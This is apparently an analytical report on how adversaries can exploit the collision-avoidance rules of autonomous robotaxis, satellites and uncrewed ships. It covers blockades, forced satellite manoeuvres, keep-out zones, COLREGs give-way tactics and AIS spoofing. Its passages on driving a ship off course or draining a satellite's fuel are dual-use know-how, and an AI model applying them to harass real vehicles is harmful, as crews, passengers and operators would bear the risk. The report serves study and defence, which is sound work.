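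On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos stalled in the gridlock after San Francisco's fireworks display. Several ran out of charge and crews had to tow them, as Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*. The city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote that the cars had struggled with growing numbers of vehicles and pedestrians and were blocking key streets by the end of the show. This is the same problem as at the busy crossing, but with many cars meeting the crowd at once.

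A third case involved a much smaller obstacle, a single van. In November 2026 a driver in San Francisco came across 23 Waymos queued behind it. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) attributes the queue to a double solid line that the cars would not cross. One of 23 human drivers would probably have crossed the line, and others would have followed. Cars running the same software are likely to respond the same way, so an opponent who found such a spot could hold up a whole queue with one parked vehicle.

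### How often people block the cars

No company appears to publish how often people deliberately block its robotaxis, per trip or per mile. All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to say even how often remote staff intervene. Waymo claims confidentiality for the stoppage data in its quarterly reports and says it disclosed the power-cut figures voluntarily.

Waymo gives no figures for attacks on cars with passengers inside. It called the attack on Fulop's car a "rare occurrence", and KQED quotes it as calling such situations "exceedingly rare" in 2024. The company made 15 million trips in 2025, so one attack a week would be one in about 290,000 trips, and one a day would be one in about 41,000. A company could fairly call either rate rare, but the difference would matter a lot to someone who travels alone every night.

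Even an accurate rate would be a poor predictor of future blockades. Mechanical faults occur more or less at random, but the number of blockades depends on how many people choose to take part. In July 2023, one small group with cones could stop about ten cars in a night.

### What operators have changed

Waymo made its clearest changes after the power cut. An alert now warns its staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which it says will give the cars "more context" and reduce requests to remote staff. The cars should then cross dark junctions with less hesitation. This is the closest Waymo's filing comes to describing more assertive driving, and the change does not apply when a person is standing in front of the car.

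Waymo's policy on moving a car with someone nearby does not seem to have changed between the first two attacks of 2026. Fulop called for a change after the January attack, but Watson got much the same answer in May.

Passengers have little control. They can contact support through the app or the screen in the car. If a car cannot proceed, Waymo tells them to stay seated with their seatbelts fastened but lets them get out if they think that is best. This advice is sensible for a breakdown, but in an attack, getting out may be the most dangerous choice. Fulop decided against it because the man outside was trying to open the doors.

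Waymo told CNN that it had cut the emergency calls it makes about passengers by more than 50% (Maxwell, 2026, *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*). But many of those calls seem to have been about passengers who had not got out at the end of a trip, some of them drunk and asleep, so the figure is weak evidence about attacks.

Operators can also withdraw from an area, as Waymo did on the night of Walz's prank. AllMind's *SF Rider Locked In Terror Ride As Mob Attacks Waymo Robotaxi* reports further suspensions after demonstrators burned several Waymos in Los Angeles in June 2025. Withdrawing protects passengers and cars, but it gives people who want the service gone what they want, at least for a while.

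Making the cars less likely to stop would create a different danger. A robotaxi that pushed past hostile people would have to distinguish them from police officers and road workers, who also block the road on purpose. *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a Waymo failed to recognise a police blockade on a San Francisco freeway, and that California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered the company to suspend freeway service. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company then stopped using freeways nationwide.

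## Satellites, keep-out zones and forced manoeuvres

Unlike a robotaxi, which can wait for a crowd to leave and be recharged if its battery runs low, a satellite cannot stop, and every change of course uses propellant that its operator usually cannot replace. An opponent who deliberately provokes an avoidance move (a forced manoeuvre) may therefore shorten the satellite's working life even if there is no collision. The move can also interrupt the satellite's work or take it to a position that suits the opponent.

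### How satellites move around each other

Two satellites on neighbouring orbits travel at several kilometres per second, but they may drift past each other at only a few centimetres per second. Unlike a car, a satellite that speeds up along its path falls behind, because it rises into a larger orbit and takes longer to go round the Earth, while one that slows down drops into a smaller orbit and pulls ahead.

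In *Transcript of a Discussion between Dr. Brian Chow and Dr. Brian Weeden* (2020), Weeden, a space-security analyst, warns against picturing satellites as fighter pilots darting in and out. In geostationary orbit, where satellites stay above one point on the equator, a satellite on a slightly different path appears to circle its neighbour once every 24 hours. In low orbit, a circuit takes 90 to 100 minutes.

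The equations of motion that Dunlap and colleagues use show how far a small burn moves a satellite. If it changes its speed along its path by Δv, then in each orbit it shifts by

3TΔv,

where T is the orbital period. In their model T is about 102 minutes, so a burn of 0.1 m/s shifts the satellite by 1.8 km per orbit, or 26 km in a day. It keeps drifting until it makes an equal burn in the opposite direction.

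With early warning, a satellite can therefore dodge with a small burn. Moving 1 km in one orbit takes a burn of 0.054 m/s, and with ten orbits' notice a tenth of that is enough. With only ten minutes' notice, the satellite needs about 1.5 m/s, even in the most favourable direction. To return to its old position, it has to stop, reverse and stop again. A 1 km dodge and return, with one orbit for each leg, takes 0.22 m/s in total.

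### What a dodge costs each side

Engineers express a satellite's fuel supply as delta-v, the total change in velocity that its remaining propellant can produce. For the 12 kg inspection craft described earlier, the 20 m/s limit corresponds to about 110 grams of hydrazine, a common thruster fuel. Moving to a different orbit takes far more. *Exotic Space Warfare* (Roberts, Staats and Melbourne, 2024) puts the propellant for climbing from 400 to 1,000 km at about a tenth of a satellite's mass. Tilting a geostationary orbit by 30 degrees and back would take twice the satellite's mass in propellant.

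If a satellite keeps 50 m/s in reserve for avoidance and uses 0.5 m/s for each dodge and return, the reserve lasts for 100 encounters. A determined pursuit would use it up much sooner, judging by the simulations in Iskender (2026), *Convex Pursuit–Evasion Games for Spacecraft Proximity Operations on Circular and Elliptical Orbits*, in which a satellite used about 2.1 m/s fleeing from an inspector for five minutes.

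| Encounter | Cost to the satellite | Encounters on a 20 m/s reserve | Encounters on a 50 m/s reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative dodge and return | 0.5 m/s | 40 | 100 |
| Five-minute pursuit | 2.1 m/s | 9 | 23 |
| Five-minute pursuit, then stopping | about 4.2 m/s | 4 | 11 |

The last row is an estimate. After five minutes the satellite is about 300 m from its old position and still moving away at about 2 m/s, so stopping takes roughly as much propellant as the original manoeuvre, and going back takes additional propellant.

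The inspector used about 4.2 m/s, more than the satellite, because it could accelerate twice as hard and did so almost the whole time. Hanlon (2018), in *Design Strategies and Tactics to Defeat Co-Orbital Anti-Satellite Capabilities*, also found that pursuit takes more fuel than escape. In simulations with two identical spacecraft, the defender escaped using 30 to 50% less fuel than the aggressor. At those ratios, an aggressor would need 71 to 100 m/s to exhaust a reserve of 50 m/s. However, Hanlon assumed that the aggressor had a deadline, and an aggressor with no deadline and a larger tank can keep coming back.

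Forcing a manoeuvre takes a lot of delta-v if the attacker has to catch the satellite, but an attacker that only has to look dangerous to the satellite's operator may need less than the victim. Starting a drift of 1 km per orbit towards another satellite and later stopping it takes 0.11 m/s, half of what the victim needs to dodge by 1 km and return. The attacker also has no particular position to return to.

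### When operators decide to dodge

Satellite operators generally move if the predicted chance of a collision exceeds one in 10,000, according to Silverstein (2023), in *Promoting International Cooperation to Avoid Collisions Between Satellites*. The prediction depends on how accurately they know both orbits. If the uncertainty is the same in every direction across the satellites' relative path, the chance is approximately

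P = (R²/2σ²) e^(−d²/2σ²).

Here d is the predicted distance at closest approach, σ is the uncertainty in that prediction, and R is the distance between the satellites' centres when they touch. For R = 10 m, as for two of the inspection craft, the threshold is as follows.

| Uncertainty σ | The operator dodges if the predicted miss is less than |
|---|---|
| 50 m | 163 m |
| 200 m | 450 m |
| 500 m | 589 m |
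| 1,000 m | Never dodges |

An opponent that keeps changing course makes its future position harder to predict. At first, this uncertainty makes the satellite dodge at greater distances. Beyond a certain point, the calculated collision probability never reaches the threshold for a manoeuvre, although the satellite is no safer. The formula also treats the other object as drifting, so it is a poor guide when someone may be steering that object towards the satellite. For deliberate close approaches, engineers use keep-out spheres instead. Iskender describes a radius of around 50 m as standard practice.

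Experts can disagree widely about how dangerous a close approach in orbit is. In April 2021, one analysis put the chance of a collision between a dead weather satellite and a spent rocket stage at one in five, while others put it at one in fifty. The two objects missed each other. Later that year, China told the United Nations that it had moved its space station twice, in July and October, to avoid satellites from SpaceX's Starlink network. The United States replied that no Starlink satellite had come close enough to endanger the station.

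Silverstein suggests that China may tolerate less risk, or that the two countries' tracking data or methods may differ. Nothing indicates that anyone deliberately steered a Starlink satellite at the station. But the case shows that the burden of avoiding a collision falls on the more cautious operator, and operators of crewed spacecraft are likely to be the most cautious. An opponent who knew an operator's threshold for manoeuvring could pose just enough risk to cross it while plausibly denying any threat.

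### A published set of inspection rules

An opponent could learn much in advance from the constraints that Dunlap and colleagues published for autonomous inspection craft. Besides following the separation and speed rules described earlier, each craft must stay within 1,000 m of the larger craft it is inspecting and on a path that would keep it clear of the others for 500 seconds if its thrusters failed.

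The thruster rule is sensible, but it could let an intruder restrict a craft's movements from far away. If the safety filter treated the intruder like a teammate, an intruder coasting straight towards the craft at 1 m/s would start to restrict the craft's movements from about 500 m away.

Another rule assumes that two approaching craft will both brake, and the filter calculates their stopping distance on that basis. In the model, two craft approaching head-on, each at 1 m/s, need about 13 m to stop before they reach the 10 m limit. If only one brakes, it needs about 26 m. An intruder that did not brake could therefore reach the limit while the gap was still shrinking at 1.4 m/s, unless the other craft escaped sideways. The robots running ORCA in the Raven tests had a similar weakness, because each relied on its neighbours to do their share of the collision avoidance.

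The rules can conflict even without an intruder. In 9.05% of 2,000 simulations with five craft, each with its own filter, at least one craft broke a constraint or found no action that satisfied them all. Every failure involved the rule against pointing a sensor at the Sun while looking at another of the craft. Without that rule, or with one central filter for all five craft, there were no failures. An operator could therefore let the filter drop the Sun rule when necessary, at some risk to the sensors. The simulations did not include anyone trying to cause such conflicts.

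Shortly before a craft would exceed its fuel limit of 20 m/s, the system steers it into a "parking orbit", a closed path that takes no fuel to maintain and circles the larger craft it is inspecting. An opponent who provoked enough manoeuvres could therefore end the active inspection without causing a collision. The parked craft would also be easy to find, and this orbit guarantees only that it stays clear of the larger craft, not of an intruder.

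### Interrupted service and displacement

A small manoeuvre may barely affect an Earth-observation satellite. After drifting 26 km along its orbit, the satellite in the example passes over its target about 3.5 seconds late, which its operator can allow for. The manoeuvre matters more if the satellite has to turn its camera away to fire its thrusters while passing over something important. Roberts and colleagues point out that larger manoeuvres can also change how often a satellite observes a place and the angle of the sunlight when it does.

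The same drift is far more serious for an inspection craft. At 1.8 km per orbit, the craft leaves its permitted 1,000 m zone within one orbit and has to use fuel to return. A communications satellite or relay may lose service whether it moves or not. *Adversarial Pursuits in Cislunar Space* (Fotiadis, Rommel and colleagues, 2025) models a spacecraft near the Moon with a hostile jammer close by. The spacecraft may lose its weak radio link with Earth if it stays, but if it moves too far from its planned path, the unstable orbit can carry it off course for weeks or even end the mission.

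That instability makes displacement more dangerous near the Moon than in low Earth orbit, where a satellite with enough fuel can usually return to its orbit. Fotiadis and colleagues warn that an attacker could nudge a spacecraft off its orbit and leave, and the spacecraft would then drift farther off course naturally.

An opponent might try to steer a satellite by choosing which side to approach from. But in orbit, a burn in one direction can send the satellite the opposite way some time later, so the opponent would have to predict when the satellite will burn as well as which way. A filter that always makes the smallest correction would make this easier, whereas an operator who can choose among several safe manoeuvres is harder to steer.

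### Keep-out zones in a pursuit

In Iskender's simulations, an inspector satellite tries to be as close as possible to a target satellite after five minutes, while the target tries to be as far away as possible. Each knows the limits of the other's thrusters. In one case, they start 500 m apart with three spherical keep-out zones between them.

| | Inspector ignores the zones | Inspector obeys the zones |
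|---|---|---|
| Final distance from the target | 228.1 m | 306.3 m |
| Inspector's clearance from the nearest zone | 49.1 m inside it | Touches the edge |
| Inspector's delta-v | 4.16 m/s | 4.20 m/s |
| Target's delta-v | 2.11 m/s | 2.12 m/s |

The zones applied to both craft but restricted only the inspector, whose best route ran through one of them, so it had to go round. The target was heading away from the inspector and the zones, and never came within 81 m of one. If the zones had been on the far side of the target, they would probably have restricted the target instead. A satellite that obeys known keep-out zones is at a disadvantage whenever its opponent can put a zone across its route.

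Obeying the zones need not add the full 78 m. With a different solver setting, Iskender found another permitted solution that ended at 255 m, which added only 27 m. The zones also did not decide whether the inspector caught the target, which required getting within 50 m. The study proves that the target could stay at least 227.7 m away whatever the inspector did.

The time available had a larger effect. In another case without zones, the inspector started 361 m from the target and was still 73 m away after five minutes, but it caught up completely when given seven and a half minutes. A detour may therefore only delay a faster pursuer, and the zones cause no delay if the pursuer treats them as optional.

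The target could guarantee a final distance of about 150 m against either inspector alone, but it had no such guarantee against both together, because no single direction took it clear of both. This part of the study is closest to herding, although the inspectors were trying to catch the target, not drive it anywhere in particular.

#### Why one solver made the pursuer flee

Iskender first tried to enforce the zones with a penalty that grows with the square of how far a path enters a zone. The solver improves the plans for both craft in small steps. Before each step, it makes a trial move and works out from there which changes would help. The trial move took the inspector's path into a zone, where the penalty influenced the path almost 20 times as strongly as the goal of reaching the target did. The solver therefore moved the inspector away, and eventually settled on a plan in which it finished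 964.6 m from the target.

The inspector fled because of a numerical error, not out of caution. A check with the target's plan held fixed showed that the inspector could have finished 305 m away without entering a zone. Adjusting the penalty weight did not help. At the lowest weight the inspector ignored the zones, and at every higher weight tested it fled.

The method that worked replaces each curved boundary with a flat one that the inspector must stay behind, then repeats the calculation as the path changes. A final step enforces the zones exactly. The method took 67 seconds, which is too slow for onboard decisions during a five-minute pursuit, while the game without zones took about 25 milliseconds. The fast but faulty solver would be a poor substitute, because an opponent could escape by keeping a zone between itself and the inspector.

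### Close approaches by inspector satellites

The Strategist's *The commercial advantage in space's grey zone* (2021) reports that in 2019 the Russian satellite Cosmos 2542 released a smaller one, Cosmos 2543, to follow a US KH-11 spy satellite. The United States acted at once to keep the Russian craft from getting dangerously close. The article does not specify how, so it is unclear whether the American satellite had to use fuel. "Close" is relative here, since Chow describes a Russian satellite operating within 100 miles (160 km) of a US satellite worth $5 billion, an incident that General John Raymond, then head of US Space Command, had called "concerning".

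A much closer approach took place on 17 October 2026, when the Russian military satellite Cosmos 2612 came close to ICEYE-X36, a commercial radar-imaging satellite registered in the United States and linked to Ukraine's war effort. *Russian Satellite's Unprecedented Shadowing Of A Very Particular Radar Imaging Satellite* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that the Russian satellite had been manoeuvring unusually for weeks. The tracking company LeoLabs described the approach as deliberate and the distance as "extreme proximity", according to *Russian Satellite Maneuvered Within 'Extreme Proximity' of Iceye Satellite, LeoLabs Reports* (Jewett, 2026). *'The West can't stop me'* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Washington also blamed Moscow for a deliberate move.

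Estimates of the distance vary. Space Scout's *Russian Military Satellite Flies Within Kilometer of American Satellite Supporting Ukrainian Military* (2026) includes a photograph of the two satellites just over 1 km apart and says they may have come within a few hundred metres of each other. The defence website TWZ, quoted in Slashdot's *Russian Satellite's Close Shadowing of Radar Imaging Satellite Is a Big Deal* (2026), said the distance may have been only 26 m. At 26 m, Cosmos 2612 would have been well inside a 50 m keep-out sphere. At a few hundred metres, a one-in-10,000 rule might or might not have required a manoeuvre, depending on how accurately the operator could predict Cosmos 2612's path.

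An expert quoted in *Russian satellite plays 'cat-and-mouse' with a commercial US spacecraft* (Wall, 2026) thought the aim was to demonstrate military prowess in a way that Ukraine could not answer. If so, making ICEYE-X36 waste fuel would have been at most a side benefit.

Other countries also fly close to foreign satellites. The American GSSAP satellites patrol the geostationary belt and, as Roberts and colleagues note, change their drift with no discernible pattern, which makes them hard to anticipate. CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* describes increasingly sophisticated close approaches by Chinese satellites in the same belt. Peck (2026) reports in *DOD eyes commercial satellites that can spy on other satellites* that the Pentagon wants cheap commercial spacecraft to inspect other satellites up close.

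The United States has also begun to practise such encounters in orbit. In the Victus Haze mission, one spacecraft pursued another (Jewett, 2026, *True Anomaly Details 'Space Pursuit' in Victus Haze Mission*). US Space Command then held its first live manoeuvring exercise, according to Tingley (2026, *US military practices orbital dogfighting in 1st-ever 'live fly' exercise in space*).

There appears to be no public case of anyone steering an autonomous satellite by exploiting its collision-avoidance software. The approaches show that states can bring a satellite close to another without its operator's consent, and the simulations show what a satellite might lose by evading. No public test has established whether an opponent could reliably steer an autonomous satellite. Militaries have good reasons to keep such incidents secret, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none has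 occurred.

### Would declared self-defence zones deter anyone?

Chow, a policy analyst, wants the United States and its allies to declare zones around their most important satellites and station "bodyguard" spacecraft inside them. He worries most about a surprise attack at the start of a war. In peacetime a rival may legally park next to an American satellite, and if this happens often enough, operators get used to it. The rival could then disable several satellites at once with almost no warning. A zone would establish in advance that coming so close was unacceptable.

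Weeden doubts that distance is the right measure. In the geostationary belt, 50, 100 and 500 km are "effectively the same thing", because a small burn is enough to start a satellite drifting towards its target. The drift formula largely supports this. Covering 50 km in a day and stopping at the end takes a velocity change of about 0.4 m/s. Covering 500 km in a day takes about 3.9 m/s, which is still only 8% of a 50 m/s reserve. Spread over ten days, the 500 km trip also needs only about 0.4 m/s.

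A 50 km boundary would therefore let a rival wait at 51 km, openly respecting the zone, and arrive within a day. Chow replied that a defence able to deal with a satellite at 50 km could also deal with one at 51 or 52 km. That may be true of a bodyguard, but it implies that the line itself provides little protection. A wider zone would give more warning of an approach by a rival trying to save fuel, but ordinary traffic would cause more false alarms.

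Hanlon proposes judging threats by the velocity change they would need to reach the satellite. This fits the physics better than a spherical keep-out zone, but it would be harder to declare as a border. The danger area would stretch along the orbit, and its size would depend on how much time the rival had.

Weeden thinks zones could give early warning and help a government decide beforehand how to respond to an intruder. He doubts that they would have much legal force, and notes that governments have been reluctant to draw red lines around satellites. He prefers to spread the work over many satellites so that losing a few matters less. Chow agrees with this as a long-term aim but argues that some older systems would remain vulnerable through the 2020s.

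When they spoke, France had said it wanted to create such zones and the United States had not backed the idea, so neither man could cite a working example. Whether the zones would deter anyone is still mostly a matter of judgement. A declared line would probably discourage a rival who wanted to avoid an open confrontation, but that rival would also know exactly how close it could loiter without causing one.

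If a satellite automatically moves away whenever another enters its keep-out zone, a rival can make it use fuel at will. Chow proposes first publicly demanding that the intruder leave, which uses no fuel, and then having a bodyguard satellite block it or push it out. Japan, France, India and Germany are planning or building bodyguard satellites, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report Highlights Global Trend Toward 'Bodyguard' Satellites*. A rival could still wear down a bodyguard by entering the zone repeatedly, but the protected satellite could stay in its orbit and keep working.

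## Uncrewed ships and the rules for avoiding collisions at sea

Ships have long had detailed rules on which of two vessels must move, though no binding international rule decides this for satellites. The current rules for ships, the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs), date from 1972. There are 41 of them, according to *COLREG*, a summary by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. The rules apply to ships with or without a crew, so anyone who wants to interfere with an uncrewed ship can read in advance how it should react.

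The rules are meant to make ships predictable, so that two crews who have never spoken know what the other will do. This predictability helps prevent collisions. According to the IMO, the Strait of Dover had 60 collisions between 1956 and 1960, but only 16 in a comparable period twenty years later, after separate lanes were introduced for each direction of traffic.

### Who has to move

When two motor vessels meet in sight of each other, their duties depend on the type of encounter.

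| Encounter | Who must act | Usual action |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on | Both vessels | Each turns right |
| Crossing | The vessel that has the other on its right | Turns or slows down to pass behind |
| Overtaking | The overtaking vessel | Passes on either side, keeping clear |

When two vessels are crossing, the give-way vessel must keep out of the way, and the stand-on vessel must keep its course and speed so that the give-way vessel can plan around it. Rules 15 and 16, as published by Portreath Harbour, require the give-way vessel to take early and substantial action and, if it can, to avoid crossing ahead of the other vessel.

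### One crossing, step by step

Suppose an uncrewed cargo ship is heading north at 5 m/s (about 10 knots). A motor vessel approaches from the east at the same speed, and each is 1,350 m from the point where their paths cross. They are 1.9 km apart and will collide in 270 seconds if neither changes course or speed.

The ship must first detect the risk of collision. Under Rule 7 in NOAA's *Navigation Rules* (2026), that risk exists if an approaching vessel's compass bearing does not appreciably change. In this case, the other vessel stays 45 degrees to the right of the ship's bow as the two get closer. If there is any doubt, the ship must assume the risk exists.

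Since the other vessel is on its right, the ship has to give way. Rule 8 requires a change of course or speed large enough for the other crew to notice, and it discourages a series of small changes. This is almost the opposite of a safety filter, which makes the smallest correction that will do. If the ship turns right by an angle θ and the other vessel carries on, the two pass at a distance of

D sin(θ/2),

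where D is their distance apart when the ship turns. This simple formula works because their speeds are equal.

| Turn to the right | Closest distance | Speed towards the destination |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 166 m | 4.9 m/s |
| 30° | 494 m | 4.3 m/s |
| 60° | 955 m | 2.5 m/s |
| 90° | 1,350 m | 0 m/s |

If the ship's software requires a passing distance of 900 m, a turn of 60 degrees is enough. The vessels are closest about three minutes later. By then the ship has moved 430 m towards its destination instead of 860 m, and it is 740 m to the right of its route. It can then start to turn back towards its route, having lost a few minutes at most.

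### The same crossing with an opponent

An opponent crossing the ship's path can also keep it from returning to its route. When the two are closest, the opponent turns onto the ship's new heading and keeps pace on its left. They are no longer on a collision course, but if the ship turned north again, they would pass within about 700 m of each other. Under Rule 8, ships should avoid course changes that lead to another close encounter, so a ship that follows the rule stays on the wrong heading. After ten minutes on this heading, it is 2.6 km to the right of its route and has covered only half the intended distance north.

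The ship could slow down instead, and it may have to if there is no room to turn. Rule 8 requires a vessel to slow down or stop if necessary to avoid a collision or gain time to assess the situation. If the ship halves its speed at the start of the crossing, an honest vessel will pass well ahead of it. But if the opponent halves its speed too, the two will still reach the crossing point together. The bearing stays at 45 degrees, and the ship still has to give way. After three rounds of this, both are moving at about 0.6 m/s, and the ship has nearly stopped.

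To do this, the opponent has to match the ship's speed and stay near it, in full view of its cameras and radar. It also has to break the rules, because a stand-on vessel must keep its course and speed. The ship's recordings would show this, which could matter in court or in an insurance claim. However, under IALA COLREG's *Rule 17*, the give-way vessel must still keep clear, so the opponent's misconduct does not free the ship to carry on.

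The same problem arises in narrow channels. A vessel less than 20 m long must not impede a ship that can navigate safely only within the channel. But under Rule 8, the ship must still comply fully with the rules on avoiding collisions when there is a risk of one. A small boat that wrongly gets in the way can therefore make a large ship slow down.

### Rules 2 and 17

Rule 2 of the COLREGs allows a vessel to depart from the rules when this is necessary to avoid immediate danger. It also holds the owner, master and crew responsible for neglecting any precaution that ordinary seamanship requires, even if they followed the other rules.

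Rule 17 limits the stand-on vessel's duty to hold its course. The stand-on vessel may act as soon as it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not doing what it should. It must act once the two are so close that the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone (*Rule 17*, 2016, from the marine insurer North of England P&I Association).

These exceptions are good protection against a crash, but they also let an opponent on either side force the ship to change course or speed. An opponent on the ship's right has priority. One on its left is supposed to give way, but if it refuses, the rules eventually require the ship to act, as in a game of Chicken where one player is obliged to swerve.

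The direction in which the ship will turn is also fairly predictable. According to IALA COLREG, a motor vessel that uses its permission to act early should, if possible, not turn left for a vessel on its left. The other vessel might belatedly turn right to pass behind it, and the two would then be turning towards each other. The ship will therefore usually turn right or slow down, whichever side the opponent comes from.

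Rule 2 does little to help against an opponent who only wants to cause delay. The ship can avoid danger within the rules by turning away or slowing down, so it has no need to depart from them. The exceptions prevent a collision, but an opponent can still usually exploit the rules to delay the ship.

A human master can do more than the text of the rules might suggest. If the same boat cut across a ship's path three times, an experienced master would probably stop treating each approach as a separate encounter, and might call the boat by radio, report it to the coastguard or choose another route. To do the same, software would have to remember earlier encounters and recognise that the boat was behaving oddly.

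### Putting seamanship into software

Programmers have to replace words such as "early" and "substantial" with numbers. Even the meaning of "head-on" is uncertain. Eriksen, Bitar and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13–17*, note that court decisions point to a limit of about 6 degrees either side of opposite courses. Their software uses 22.5 degrees, which an earlier study recommended for robustness.

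The moment when Rule 17 requires action is harder to calculate, because it depends on how quickly the other vessel can turn. In the example above, the gap closes at about 7 m/s. A small boat that can get clear in 20 seconds can wait until the gap is 140 m, while a large ship that needs three minutes has to act by about 1.3 km. The uncrewed ship may not know how long the other vessel needs, and it cannot see whether anyone on the other bridge is paying attention.

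Eriksen and colleagues divide collision avoidance among three programs. The first plans an energy-saving route around fixed obstacles. The second determines once a minute which rule applies to each nearby vessel and adjusts the route. The third, for emergencies, checks for danger every five seconds and can act whether or not the rules require the ship to give way.

The rule-based program treats a crossing vessel as a risk if it predicts that the two will pass within 900 m of each other in the next 270 seconds. To avoid switching back and forth, it ends the encounter only when the predicted distance is at least 2,000 m, or the closest point is more than 290 seconds away or more than 20 seconds in the past. These wider limits are sensible, but they let an opponent who has triggered the give-way rule keep it active from farther away.

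This design applies Rule 17 based on the distance between the vessels. The rule-based program holds course when the ship has priority, and the emergency program intervenes when the other vessel comes too close. Neither program needs to determine whether the other crew is asleep, mistaken or hostile, so the ship responds to a hostile vessel as it would to a careless one.

*Towards A COLREGs Compliant Autonomous Surface Vessel in a Constrained Channel* (Meyers, McCord and colleagues, 2022) describes a small vessel, the Jetyak, that applies the rules by drawing a forbidden zone next to each vessel ahead of it and planning a path around the zone. The difference between the two vessels' headings determines the type of encounter, which determines where the zone goes. The Jetyak completed a 3.4-nautical-mile (6.3 km) trip on the Charles River in Boston, dealing with real traffic at close quarters.

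An opponent could shift the Jetyak's forbidden zone by moving or turning. The software also predicts that other vessels will keep a constant velocity, which is reasonable for ordinary traffic but not for a vessel reacting to the Jetyak. When applying the rules, it ignores vessels behind the Jetyak, so an opponent approaching from there would not trigger a zone.

The method in *A COLREGs-Compliant Conflict Resolution Strategy for Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (Thakar, Agrawal and Sujit, 2023) applies the rules more literally. In a crossing, the stand-on vessel never changes its path and the give-way vessel always detours. This is efficient if every vessel follows the method, but it has no equivalent of Rule 17 for cases where one doesn't.

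### Simulated vessels that broke the rules

Eriksen and colleagues tested their controller in three simulations, using a model of the Telemetron, a fast boat that can sail with or without a crew. Some of the other vessels broke the rules or turned dangerously close to the Telemetron. The table compares these vessels with one that did neither.

| What the other vessel did | Closest distance |
|---|---|
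| Gave way as required | 634.3 m |
| Failed to give way | 185.5 m |
| Turned suddenly across the boat's path | 326.4 m |
| Turned suddenly across the boat's path from closer by | 106.6 m |

There were no collisions. When the last of these vessels turned, the emergency program slowed the boat and then steered it behind the other vessel. The result was good for 2019, but the controller had exact data on every vessel's position, course and speed, which a real ship's sensors would not provide.

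The second case also shows how hard the rules are to program. When the crossing vessel failed to give way, the controller turned the boat left. The paper describes this as the action Rule 17 advises, but its own summary of the rule warns against turning left in a crossing. In the simulation the manoeuvre was safe because the other vessel held its course. If it had made a late turn to the right, the two could have turned into each other's path.

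The simulations tested vessels that broke the rules more than vessels that were hostile. A vessel that fails to give way creates a single danger, whereas a hostile one can respond to the boat's evasion and try again. Eriksen and colleagues left hostile behaviour to future work. They suggested letting the software move a vessel directly from an ordinary encounter to the emergency category. The existing software had to judge the situation safe before it could make that change.

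Their results table gives distances but not how long each encounter delayed the ship, so it cannot show how much an opponent could slow it down. A test of that would need another vessel that reacts to the controller's manoeuvres, and would have to record the delay as well as the closest approach.

### Seizures, blocking and false contacts

The best-known cases of interference with uncrewed vessels depended on there being no crew aboard. In August 2022, a ship of Iran's Revolutionary Guards began towing a US Navy Saildrone, a small wind-powered vessel with cameras, in the Persian Gulf. It released the Saildrone after a US patrol ship and a helicopter arrived. A few days later, an Iranian warship in the Red Sea hauled two more Saildrones aboard and released them the next day. Iranian state media said the navy had removed them from a shipping route to prevent accidents.

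Nothing in the public accounts suggests that Iran exploited an avoidance rule. The Saildrones were slow and had nobody on board to object or cut a tow line, so better collision-avoidance software would have helped little. Seizing a crewed naval vessel would have been a far more serious step because it would have meant detaining sailors.

Blocking manoeuvres rely on the other side's wish to avoid a collision, but the prominent examples involve crewed ships. Chinese coastguard vessels have repeatedly cut across the path of Philippine boats supplying an outpost at Second Thomas Shoal in the South China Sea. Some of the Philippine crews kept going, and vessels collided in October 2023 and March 2024. An uncrewed supply boat that always turned away would probably have been easier to stop.

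Blocking is also dangerous for the blocker. In August 2025, a Chinese coastguard ship and a Chinese warship collided while chasing a Philippine vessel near Scarborough Shoal.

An opponent willing to use force doesn't need to exploit an avoidance rule. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) includes a May 2026 resolution on the Strait of Hormuz that attributes attacks on 38 merchant ships to Iran and puts the number of stranded vessels at more than 1,500. Exploiting an avoidance rule is more useful to someone who wants to delay a ship without firing on it and be able to call the encounter a misunderstanding.

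An adversary can create a false contact without using a vessel. Most large ships carry an automatic identification system (AIS), which broadcasts their identity, position, course and speed by radio. Ordinary AIS messages include no proof of who sent them or that the position is true. In June 2021, AIS data showed a British and a Dutch warship approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while webcams showed both in port in Odesa. The false tracks seem to have had a political purpose, and there is no sign that anyone meant them to make a nearby ship give way.

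An autonomous ship that trusted AIS could respond to a false vessel on its right as it would to a real one. Eriksen and colleagues suggest their rule-based program might use AIS because its data is usually less noisy than radar tracking, though they acknowledge that AIS has reliability problems. The Jetyak relies on radar instead, so a false AIS message alone would not divert it.

Comparing AIS with radar can help identify false contacts, but a missing radar echo does not prove that a contact is false. Under Rule 6, ships must allow for the possibility that radar will not detect small vessels at an adequate range. Rule 7 prohibits assumptions based on scanty information, but it also requires ships to assume a risk of collision when in doubt. A cautious ship might therefore give way to a contact it cannot confirm, at least until it is close enough to check with a camera.

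Rules allowing ships to use the VHF data exchange system (VDES) instead of AIS are expected to take effect on 1 January 2028 (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). VDES can authenticate messages, which should make it harder to invent a ship or impersonate a real one. However, ships will still be allowed to use AIS, and a genuine sender can still report a false position over VDES.

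### The code for autonomous ships

IMO adopted its first safety code for autonomous and remotely operated ships in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July but is voluntary. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, which would come into force on 1 January 2032. Until then, governments can try out the voluntary code and use the experience to revise it.

The code covers cargo ships but not warships or other government ships in non-commercial service, so it would not have applied to the Saildrones. It requires autonomous navigation systems to be able to avoid collisions in accordance with the COLREGs and gives autonomous ships no privilege over conventional ones. Other vessels therefore do not have to give them extra room, and an autonomous ship does not gain priority if its software has difficulty handling an encounter.

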